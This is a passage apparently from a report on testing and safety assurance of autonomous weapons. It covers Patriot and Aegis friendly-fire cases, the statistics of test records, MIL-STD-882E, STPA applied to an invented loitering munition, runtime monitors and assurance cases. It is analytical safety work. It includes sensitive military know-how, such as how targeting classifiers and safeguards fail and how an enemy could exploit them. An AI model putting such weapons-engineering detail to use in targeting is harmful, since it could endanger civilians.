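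The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor was a new type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found White's jet instead of a ballistic missile, and White was killed.

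The official summary, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, instead suggests that the command centre staff meant to fire, because it states that they had to launch an interceptor quickly. If they did, the main fault was the false track. If Hawley is right, the procedure was also at fault, because an order meant as "prepare" made the machine fire. The summary does not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet, and the military took more than 20 months to release its report, according to Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*.

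No test before the war could have covered the standby rule, because commanders invented it in the ten days between the two accidents, but a short simulator session would probably have revealed the problem. The accident is a good argument for the retesting that Directive 3000.09 now calls for when a weapon's operating states change.

### What people knew before the war

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success, since Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and none did any damage. But the board also found that IFF had performed very poorly, and that this was no surprise because many training exercises had shown the same problem. It was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix.

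It also found that the Army had set Patriot up for the wrong kind of war, with largely automatic procedures suited to a heavy missile attack. In 30 days of fighting there were nine engagements of enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

Hawley writes that some of the same kinds of incident had occurred in operational tests between the two Gulf wars, and that the Army did not act on them. He had himself warned against the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. Crews at the front also had doubts. In *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Dallas television station, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic problems with Patriot had contributed to White's death. According to a broadcast quoted in an AI Incident Database article, operators in a battery Riggs spent time with sometimes saw incoming missiles on their screens that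 did not exist.

Testing had found some evidence of the problem, but the people who received it did not have to act on it. That is still partly true, since the Pentagon's testing officials have no vote on whether to field an autonomous weapon.

Trials would still have been unlikely to produce a shootdown by chance. Patriot hit two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 flights. At that rate, a trial with 100 friendly flights would have had roughly a 0.5 percent chance of shooting one down. Testers would have had to arrange the conditions, for example by sending a friendly jet with a dead transponder down the approach to its base and recording how many crews accepted the label on the screen.

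### The *Vincennes* and the South African gun

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a computerised combat system that combines radar data and controls the ship's missiles. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members told the captain it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

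In this case the system's data were largely correct, but the crew misread them. The large screens in front of the captain made this easier because they did not show altitude, so he depended on what others called out. Aegis would have done well in a test of its radar and software alone. To find the weakness, testers would have had to put a full crew under pressure, with gunfire and several contacts at once, and then compare what people reported with what the system had recorded.

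The *Vincennes* incident is also the strongest argument for more automation. A system that acted on its own data, with a rule against firing on climbing aircraft that transmit civilian codes, might not have fired. The same kind of automation would not have saved the Tornado, because its flight path and lack of an identification signal both met the criteria for a missile.

In October 2007 a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun went out of control during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than ten. Writers on autonomous weapons often cite the accident because the gun could aim and fire under computer control, and journalists at first suspected the software. The South African military later blamed an undetected mechanical failure. If that is right, we can learn little about machine judgement from the accident and more about ordinary engineering,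 such as whether a gun has physical stops that still hold when a part breaks.

### The *Gettysburg*

The most recent case with a detailed public investigation also involved an Aegis cruiser. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile hit the first jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

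The strike group had launched its first attack on the Houthis in Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than expected. The F/A-18 hit by the *Gettysburg* had been misidentified as one of those missiles. The ship's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* details several sources of information that had failed or were unreliable. The ship's IFF was not working, and the people on watch did not know. Link 16, the data link over which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

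The captain of the *Gettysburg* decided to fire, whereas the Patriot that shot down White fired because of an automatic mode. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reported that investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The *Vincennes* crew had misread good data, while the *Gettysburg* crew trusted bad data. Telling crews to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would therefore have prevented one accident and made the other more likely. Both crews needed a way to tell how good their information was at that moment.

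The cruiser had also had little practice with the strike group whose air defence it was coordinating, having spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with it. According to Air Force Times, an officer on watch went almost five minutes after the first report of the shooting without ordering a cease-fire, although someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The two launches were about a minute apart, so even a prompt order might have come too late for both jets.

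The Navy's public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to a lack of joint training and cohesion, and to people on the cruiser not speaking up. It does not mention equipment. Yet Navy officials told reporters, including The War Zone's, that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the service had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the accident. More than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting. Tests of ships and aircraft working together should find such a widespread fault before combat.

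Such fixes now reach ships faster. Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who runs the Navy's combat-system programmes, said in April 2026 that automated testing helps the Navy judge quickly whether an update is ready for a ship at sea (Taylor, 2026, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*). Automated tests work well for software faults, but they are unlikely to reveal that a tired watch team has not noticed that its IFF system has failed.

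### Sorting the faults

The table separates the faults by kind. "Rules of use" covers orders, procedures and rules of engagement.

| Case | Machine | Interface | Training | Rules of use | Testing that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Broad missile criteria; failed IFF | No cockpit warning of the IFF failure | Taught to fire early and trust the system | Allowed firing on the computer's label | Developmental tests on friendly flight paths; operational tests with dead transponders |
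| F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track | "Ready" led straight to firing | Drills instead of problem-solving | Untested standby rule | Operational tests with radar interference; a simulator check of the new rule |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Largely sound | Altitude missing from the main screens | Poor handling of stress | Allowed firing on a perceived threat | Operational tests with a full crew under pressure |
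| South African gun, 2007 | Mechanical failure, by the official account | Not established | Not established | Soldiers within the gun's reach | Developmental tests of worn and broken parts; inspections in service |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Faulty IFF and data link | Watch team unaware that IFF was down | Little practice with the strike group | Air-defence plan not sent to every unit | Fleet-wide tests of ships and aircraft together, with faults introduced on purpose |

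Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, people chose the broad missile criteria, so these could equally go under rules of use. But in every case except the gun, faults in people and procedures mattered at least as much as faults in equipment. Developmental tests of separate components would have missed most of them. Operational tests would have been more likely to find them, but only if testers had disabled something beforehand without telling the crew.

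### Whether a supervisor can prevent the next one

After the Patriot accidents, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley is much less confident that this can work, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. He quotes the general who asked for his help in 2004: "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He considers it unreasonable, in many respects, to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

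Hawley writes that US policy had required "positive human control" over automated weapons for about 20 years without clearly defining it. Officials often treated the requirement as met if someone was sitting at the console. Hawley believes an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

Hawley therefore most wanted to change the training. Before 2003 the Army had mostly drilled crews in fixed procedures and certified those who could repeat them, which left the crews as poor at handling unusual situations as the software was. After the accidents it added false tracks and similar problems to the course and taught trainees to question the computer's labels. But it did not make the training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley reported in 2017 that tests of Patriot software upgrades were still producing incidents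 like those of 2003, especially when events did not go as planned.

He would keep the automatic mode, because a crew that insisted on checking every shot could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles. The Air Force's response to White's death shows the danger of restricting fire too much. It barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and warnings of ballistic missiles are often too short to get that permission. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

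Hawley's account is personal, as he had warned the Army and felt vindicated. However, the Defense Science Board independently reached similar conclusions about automatic operation and crews' trust in the software. The controlled experiments on automation bias in a later section better test how people supervise automated systems.

### How far the evidence goes

These are a handful of accidents in more than 35 years. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, adds the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and of a Ukrainian airliner in Iran in 2020, but there are still too few for statistics. Nearly all involve defensive weapons operated by a crew. None involves a weapon that searches the ground for vehicles to attack, so they are little help in estimating how often such a weapon would mistake a drilling rig for a launcher.

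These accidents are also hard to turn into a rate. In 2003 Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about one engagement in six was a mistake. Measured against 41,000 friendly flights, the rate is about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, which would make the rate one in a million or lower. Each figure measures something different, and an official could pick whichever suited the argument. Correct decisions not to fire are also easy to overlook. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, coalition forces did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.

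Most near misses go uncounted. After an F-16 went down over the Strait of Hormuz in early December 2026, a US official told CNN that near misses from friendly fire had been common there, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*. Investigators had not yet established whether friendly fire brought that jet down. Records of near misses would be more useful to testers than another inquiry into a single loss, because near misses are more frequent and the crews survive to explain what they saw.

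Early explanations can also be wrong. When three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers would take to mean missiles fired from the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible, so the accident may not belong among those involving automated weapons.

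Investigators know the outcome of an accident, which makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers to ready status, because it judged that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this plain hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Secrecy also makes the accidents harder to judge. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the board acknowledges in its public summary that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in the *Gettysburg* report.

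### Does it apply to weapons that learn?

An obvious reply is that Patriot in 2003 was old technology. People had written its criteria for identifying a missile, and had made them too broad. A modern system trained on many examples, perhaps with a camera as well as radar, might easily distinguish a Tornado from an anti-radiation missile. Hawley had heard such replies before and summed them up as "We're better now, and that old stuff doesn't apply."

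It is partly right. Neither the accident rates of 2003 nor the particular mistake can be used to judge a learned model. The repair would also be different. After the Tornado was shot down, engineers could look up the criteria and narrow them. A learned model may have no such list to correct, so they would have to retrain it and then check that the new version had not become worse at something else.

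Other lessons do not depend on how the software works. Any classifier can go wrong when an input it relies on fails silently, as IFF did on the Tornado and the *Gettysburg*. Any change in procedure can interact badly with an automatic mode, as the standby rule did. Users will learn to stop checking a system that is right nearly all the time. This may be a bigger problem with a better classifier, because users will see fewer errors.

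Without an operator, boredom at the console is no longer a problem, but the commander who decides where to send the weapon becomes the one who trusts it too much. If Hawley is right that a poorly trained crew adds almost nothing, the Patriot accidents are partly evidence about unsupervised weapons. The munition in the valley would face much the same conditions as the battery in Kuwait: an object that fits the wrong category, no working link to anyone who could identify it correctly, and permission to fire.

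## Safety analysis before and after trials

Testers have to think of a dangerous situation before they can arrange one. A trial with a dead transponder might well have revealed the weakness that led a Patriot to shoot down a Tornado, but someone would have had to suggest that trial. Safety engineers search for such situations systematically, then combine what they find with trials and built-in limits to argue that a weapon is safe enough to use. Trials alone are not enough to show this, because a run of successes proves little about rare failures.

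### What a clean record proves

Suppose a munition makes 30 test attacks and never hits the wrong thing. If it fails at random in a fraction p of its attacks, the chance of 30 clean attacks is (1 − p)^30. That chance is about 55 percent for a failure rate of 2 percent, so a munition that fails that often could easily get a clean record by luck, but it drops to 5 percent for a failure rate of 9.5 percent. Statisticians call 9.5 percent the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate, because a munition with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95 percent of such test series.

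After n independent trials with no failures, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| About 3 million | 1 in a million |

A team that fires one munition a day would need more than eight years without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the team allows for a single failure, it would need about 4,740 trials, which would take about 13 years.

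As with Patriot's record, the error rate depends on what the team counts. A munition that misjudges one truck in 1,000 and examines 50 trucks per flight has about a 5 percent chance of misjudging at least one truck on each flight.

Even these bounds assume that the trials are independent, and trials often are not. Recognition software tends to produce the same output for the same image. If the 30 attacks were ten runs at each of three parked launchers in the same weather, the evidence may be worth little more than three trials, for which the upper bound is 63 percent. Repositioning targets takes time and money, which encourages this sort of repetition at test ranges.

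The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If the munition always mistook drilling rigs for launchers and met a rig on 2 percent of its missions, it would still get through 30 randomly chosen missions without a mistake more than half the time. On a range with no rigs, it would never make this mistake. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) point out that testers probably won't know how often each situation will arise in real use, so they cannot draw a proper random sample. An enemy can also change the mix of situations on purpose, for example by parking civilian trucks where launchers usually hide.

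Software updates are a further problem because the bound on the failure rate applies only to the version tested. Trials of last month's recognition model count as evidence for this month's only if someone can argue that the changes did not matter. A team that updated its model every week and started again from zero would need 428 clean trials a day to keep showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Only simulation could supply that many, and the simulation would also need checking.

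Before fielding a system that contains explosives, the Pentagon typically wants the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, according to Sparrow and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that advises the Pentagon. Nobody can run enough trials to show that the risk is this low, so engineers establish it by analysis. But they understand how explosives behave much better than how a learned model behaves.

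### When every copy makes the same mistake

With the same failure rate, mistakes can come one at a time or all together. If 100 human operators each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong truck, their mistakes will usually be isolated. But 100 identical machines with the same individual error rate will all respond in the same way to the same trigger, so if one attacks the wrong truck, they all will.

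| | 100 independent operators | 100 identical machines |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one error | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of three or more errors | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 100 err | 1 in 10^300 | 0.1% |

(The 9.5 percent here has nothing to do with the 30 firings above.)

Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same moment across a whole force. Compared with a group of 100 that has the same average error rate but whose members fail independently, 100 such machines will go wrong on far fewer days, but when they do, they could attack 100 wrong trucks. A requirement that specifies only an average error rate would treat the two groups as equally safe.

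Real forces fall somewhere between these extremes. Human errors are not fully independent, since the Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same system. Identical munitions may also label the same truck differently when their sensors view it from different angles. Copies do have one advantage, since engineers can correct a fault once and send the correction to all of them. Until they do, an enemy who discovers what causes one munition to err can exploit the same fault in the rest.

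Testing 100 copies against one scene adds much less evidence than testing one copy against 100 different scenes. Commanders can limit the damage from an error by launching a few munitions first and checking what they hit before sending more. Loading different recognition models onto different munitions might also help, but testers would then have several models to examine, and models trained on the same pictures could still make the same mistakes.

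### The US system-safety standard

The main American method for judging such risks comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires their designers to follow it. Engineers list a system's hazards, estimate how bad and how likely the resulting mishaps would be, reduce the risks, and check that the reductions worked. An official must then accept the remaining risk before the system puts anyone in danger, including during a test. The programme office keeps the hazard list up to date for as long as the weapon is in service.

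The standard has four severity categories. "Catastrophic" covers any mishap that could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, cause significant, irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. "Critical" includes permanent partial disability, "marginal" includes injuries that cause someone to miss a day's work, and "negligible" covers anything less. A strike that killed one person at the well and a strike that killed thirty would both count as catastrophic, even though the second is worse.

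Severity and probability together give a level of risk. The figures in brackets are examples from the standard's appendix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
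| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A deadly hazard can never rate as low risk unless engineers eliminate it. Using trials alone, they would need 2,995 accident-free trials to lower its rating from high to serious, and about three million to lower it from serious to medium.

The standard makes little use of failure rates for software, because one program's record is a poor guide to how the next will perform. Engineers instead assess how much control the software has and how much harm it could cause, and these assessments determine the minimum amount of analysis and testing. The table shows what the Department of Defense requires when a mishap could kill someone.

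| Software control category | What the software does | Minimum work for a deadly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware when nothing can safely intervene in time | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to act, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | The same as for category 1 |
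| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, with several independent safeguards | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | None |

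These categories describe a software function, not the whole weapon, so they do not match the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The munition in the valley belongs in category 1 after it loses its link. While the link holds and an operator must approve each attack, category 2 seems a better fit than category 3. Its makers might argue for category 3, which would spare them the code analysis, but an operator who sees only the munition's own picture and label is hardly an independent safeguard. Where someone could die, the standard requires as much work in category 2 as in category 1, so having a supervisor with time to intervene does not reduce the makers' work.

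Code analysis is less clearly useful for a learned model, which may contain no written criteria to check. Sparrow and colleagues argue that such software generally can't be followed line by line. A programme could complete every required analysis without finding out which objects its model misclassifies as launchers.

A programme can continue with unfinished analysis, but if the analysis is for a category 1 function that could kill, the programme must record a high risk. The manager then either pays for the missing work or asks a more senior official to accept the risk. A representative of the troops who will use the weapon must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

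An appendix offers another way to rate a software fault, by counting the independent safeguards left between the fault and a death. The risk is high with none left, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. A wrong label is therefore a high risk once the munition's link has failed, because no safeguard remains between the label and the attack. If an operator approved each attack, the risk would drop to serious, provided that the operator actually catches wrong labels.

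The standard also ranks the remedies. Engineers should remove the hazard if they can, and otherwise change the design to reduce it. After that come engineered safety features, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures and training. Programmes should avoid relying only on that last group for hazards that could kill. Patriot's standby rule was only a procedure, and it failed within days. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the standard gives little detail on which remedies suit which level of risk, and proposes borrowing from a safety standard for cars.

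### Civilians and the standard

The standard defines a mishap as unintentional. Destroying the drilling rig would be a mishap, because nobody meant to kill the people around it. But if the truck really was a launcher and the commander knowingly accepted that bystanders would die, the strike would not be a mishap, and the usual hazard analysis might never consider the bystanders.

The Pentagon partly addressed this in September 2023 with an amendment described in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023). The amendment defines civilian harm, and under it programmes should identify requirements for reducing that harm and write them into their specifications. The action plan behind the amendment had called for safety reviews to include features such as a planned way to abort after launch and an adjustable explosive yield. None of the changes Hales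 lists makes those features compulsory.

DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a new edition. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cites the existing edition in a safety supplement it issued in May.

### What a weapons safety review adds

According to Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, any munition that a US service could use in joint operations needs a joint weapons safety review, because an Army munition, for example, may be stored in a ship's magazine, near radars and fuel that its designers did not consider. Reviewers examine whether forces can store, handle, transport and use the munition safely throughout its life. Their endorsement helps justify moving the programme into formal development, so the initial safety work should be complete by then.

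The review gives people outside the programme a chance to object while changes are still fairly cheap. It is separate from the senior review of autonomous weapons. Hall, then an analyst on the Joint Staff, expected the review practice of 2017 to suit autonomous weapons with only minor modifications.

That may be optimistic. Storage, handling and transport mainly endanger the people who own the munition, and armed forces have long experience of preventing accidental explosions. Selecting the wrong truck as a target is a different kind of failure. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) describes MIL-STD-882E as a baseline requirement in the guide to these reviews, so reviewers are likely to face the standard's difficulty with learned software. Reusing old reviews, as the Pentagon now encourages for counter-drone weapons, would carry that difficulty over.

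### Finding the dangerous commands

A munition can kill the wrong people even when every part works. Many safety analyses begin with a part that might break, but System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begins with the losses people want to avoid and works down to the commands that could cause them. Leveson and Thomas set out the method in a 2018 handbook, and the Department of Defense guidebook summarises it in four steps. The example below is a loitering munition, and its details are invented.

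The analysts first agree on the losses to prevent, such as the death of civilians or friendly troops, or the failure of the mission because a launcher survives to shoot down an aircraft. Counting mission failure as a loss stops them from making the munition "safe" by ensuring that it never attacks. They then identify hazards, which are conditions of the system that could lead to those losses. For example, the munition might dive on something other than a launcher, attack outside its permitted area or half hour, come down armed near people, or fail to attack a real launcher. Each hazard becomes a rule for the design, such as "the munition must not attack outside its area".

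Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The commander gives the operator an area and a time limit. The operator sends the munition search orders, approvals and aborts. The munition's decision software commands the flight controls and the warhead. Video, labels, position and the state of the link travel the other way. Drawing the diagram can already expose a problem, such as the lack of any signal to tell the operator that the munition has started to act without approval.

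The third step of STPA is to ask how each command could be unsafe. There are four possibilities: the command is missing, it is given when it is dangerous, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.

| Command | Missing | Given when dangerous | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort, from the operator | People walk up to the truck during the dive and nobody aborts | The abort diverts the munition onto a nearby house | The abort arrives when the munition can no longer pull up | The munition breaks off, then resumes the attack by itself |
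| Attack, from the software | A launcher is in view but the munition keeps circling | The truck is a drilling rig | The dive starts just before the half hour ends and finishes after it | The warhead stays armed after the munition breaks off |
| Switch to attacking without approval, when the link fails | Jamming protects a real launcher | The link has dropped for only a moment while the operator is about to refuse | The switch happens before the munition has processed the operator's last order | The permission continues after the link returns |

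Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could come about. For example, if a dive lasts ten seconds and the munition needs the last three to pull up, an abort must arrive within the first seven. If video takes one second to reach the operator and the command takes another to get back, the operator has five seconds to notice the people, decide and press the button. The abort could come too late because the operator is watching another munition or assumes that this one will break off by itself when people appear, or because the abort button is two menus deep.

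If the link fails but the screen still shows it working, the operator might press the abort button, see the command go out and not realise that the weapon never received it.

These stories lead directly to requirements and tests.

| What goes wrong | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The operator reacts too late | The screen shows how long an abort will still work | Make people appear at unpredictable moments in simulated dives and count the operators who abort within five seconds |
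| The software ignores an abort during the dive | The munition obeys aborts until three seconds before impact | Send aborts throughout dives by unarmed munitions, including right at the limit and over a slow link |
| The screen hides a lost link | The operator sees the loss within one second | Cut the link mid-dive without warning and ask the operator who is in control |
| Permission to attack alone outlasts the lost link | The permission ends when the link returns | Cut and restore the link at every stage of a search |
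| The abort itself endangers people | The munition has a safer place to go | Abort at different heights and map where the munitions land |

The table lists specific moments for the team to test the abort function, and it covers the operator and the screen as well as the munition. With only a general instruction to "test the abort function", the team might have carried out one successful abort under easy conditions.

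The best evidence for STPA in the Department of Defense guidebook is a 2023 case by Bowers and Thomas. A team applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the aircraft had gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before its test flights. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, and its analysis led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. In some cases it was unclear how control passed between the person and the software, and the manoeuvre meant to make that handover safe might have been dangerous.

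That is an impressive number of problems to find after the official checks. However, the case does not show how many a second team of experts would have found with another method, or how many STPA missed. According to the guidebook, results depend heavily on who does the analysis, and STPA does not estimate probabilities. STPA would readily lead analysts to write "the munition attacks something that is not a launcher", but someone who knew the valley would still have to identify drilling rigs as a possible mistaken target.

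### A monitor that can overrule the weapon

If engineers cannot predict everything a learned controller will do, they can use runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor checks the munition during flight. When the munition is about to break a safety limit, the monitor takes over and steers it to a safer condition. The monitor does not depend on how the controller makes decisions, so engineers can replace the controller without redesigning the monitor.

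An area boundary suits this approach well. Engineers can write the boundary as coordinates, have the monitor check the munition's position against it many times a second, and sometimes prove mathematically that the monitor's program will always order a turn in time. A munition that flies at 50 metres a second and needs four seconds to turn away can cover 200 metres in that time, so the monitor has to order the turn well before the munition reaches the boundary. Time limits and fixed no-strike sites work similarly. If planners know where the well is, the monitor can block attacks within 300 metres of it.

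The guarantee depends on three assumptions that a proof about the program does not cover. The measured position must be correct, which is doubtful if the enemy is jamming or faking satellite navigation signals. The flight controls must still work. The recovery action must be safer than the action it replaces, which it may not be when an armed munition is over a village.

Wrong identification is much harder for a monitor to catch. Engineers used machine learning to tell a launcher from a drilling rig because nobody can write down the difference as a short list of coordinates or pixel values. To notice the error, the monitor would have to recognise the truck better than the main software does, and it would then be too complex to trust without extensive testing of its own. The Department of Defense guidebook calls defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time "a significant challenge".

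Engineers can use partial substitutes. The monitor could block any attack when the software reports low confidence, but this would not have stopped the munition in the valley, whose software reported high confidence and was wrong. The monitor could also require confirmation from a second sensor, such as one that detects radio signals typical of an air-defence unit. That would probably protect the drilling rig, but it would also spare launchers that were not transmitting. A separate detector for people could stop the attack if it detected the crowd at the well. It would fail if they were under an awning, and an enemy could protect a launcher by standing dummies around it.

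Runtime assurance also lets a test team try riskier behaviour during trials, because a monitor is there to recover the aircraft if something goes wrong. The guidebook warns against adding such monitors late in development instead of designing them in from the start. The monitors also use some of the munition's computing power and need testing themselves.

### Arguing the case

An assurance case sets out the whole argument for a weapon's safety so that other people can check it. It begins with a claim, divides that into smaller claims, and continues until evidence can support each of them. For the munition, the main claim might be: "This version is safe enough to hunt launchers in open desert, including for up to half an hour without a link." That would depend on at least four smaller ones:

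- it stays within its area and time limit, according to a proof of the monitor's program and flights under jamming;
- it distinguishes launchers from other vehicles, according to trials and a hidden set of test images;
- operators can stop an attack while the link holds, according to the simulator tests of the abort;
- every software update keeps these properties, according to repeat tests.

The team must also look for "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. One obvious defeater here is that the test images contain no drilling rigs. The team could collect pictures of rigs and test again, or narrow the main claim to places with no drilling. If it can do neither, it should not make the claim.

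A safety case lets a reviewer see which claims rest on a proof, which on 30 firings and which on somebody's opinion. The reviewer can then reject the weak claims, or ask why the case treats ten runs at the same launcher as ten separate trials. The case does not guarantee how the munition will behave.

Confidence in the main claim can be much lower than confidence in each of the smaller claims supporting it. If the main claim needs all four smaller claims to be true, and reviewers are independently 95 percent sure of each, they should be only about 81 percent sure that all four are true. The 81 percent figure is imprecise because it is calculated from judgements. The Department of Defense guidebook lists calculating overall confidence as one of the method's difficulties, along with the time and effort needed to build a case and keep it manageable.

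The most serious mistakes may not appear in the safety case diagram. The people who write the safety case decide which claims and defeaters to include, and they usually want the weapon to succeed. An orderly document can also make a thin argument look thorough. A reviewer from outside the programme, with time and access to the raw test data, would be more likely to notice what was left out.

The team also has to revise the safety case after the weapon enters service. If crews report that the munition has been circling drilling rigs in other valleys, the evidence no longer supports the claim about recognising launchers, even if nobody has died. MIL-STD-882E requires an official to accept the risk again when it turns out to be higher than the programme thought. Until engineers correct the model, that official can restrict where troops use the munition, withdraw it, or accept the higher risk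 in writing.

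## Trials and simulation

Much of the evidence for an assurance case has to come from testing the weapon. A single flight against a real truck takes a test range, a crew and perhaps most of a day, so testers start with cheap tests they can run thousands of times and save real flights for questions that nothing else can settle. Tests that cover a huge number of situations have to simplify them, as the Department of Defense guidebook notes, and the most realistic trials cost too much to run in many situations.

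For the munition that hunts launchers, the order would look something like this.

| Stage | What is real | What testers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images | The recognition model | How often it confuses launchers with other vehicles |
| Simulation | The munition's software | How whole searches go in many kinds of terrain, weather and enemy action |
| Simulation on the onboard computer | The software and its hardware | Whether the software decides quickly enough |
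| Mixed live and simulated event | Some of the aircraft and people | How the munition and its operator cope with threats that are too dangerous or costly to supply |
| Flight on another aircraft | The software, real air and real sensors | Whether it copes with wind, vibration and glare |
| Range flight with an inert warhead | The munition, without explosive | Whether it finds and dives on the right vehicle |
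| Range flight with a live warhead | The complete weapon | Whether the fuze and warhead work |

The guidebook advises testers to repeat this cycle several times. They first test one component, such as the launcher detector and its camera, then add the rest of the perception software, then test the whole munition, and finally test several munitions together. In each cycle, testers learn from the cheap tests where the software nearly always succeeds and where it nearly always fails. Repeating those cases in the air adds little, so testers should use their flights for the uncertain cases.

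Using simulation to choose which scenes to test in flight is efficient, but a scene missing from the simulation, such as a drilling rig, won't be tested in flight either. A team could guard against such gaps by reserving some flights for scenes that outsiders choose.

### Data that the developers never see

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) separates four sets of data.

| Set | Who has it | What it is for |
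|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | Teaching the model |
| Validation | Developers | Adjusting the settings of the learning process |
| Test | Developers and testers | Checking the finished model in the same way on both sides |
| Independent test | Testers only | Judging how the model will perform in military use |

The testers keep the last set to themselves because developers can fit a model to a test without meaning to. Suppose they train 20 versions of the launcher detector, each of which is right 90 percent of the time, and score them all on the same 200 images. Luck will typically move each score up or down by about two percentage points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will score about 94 percent on average. The developers will keep that one, but on new images it will still be right only 90 percent of the time.

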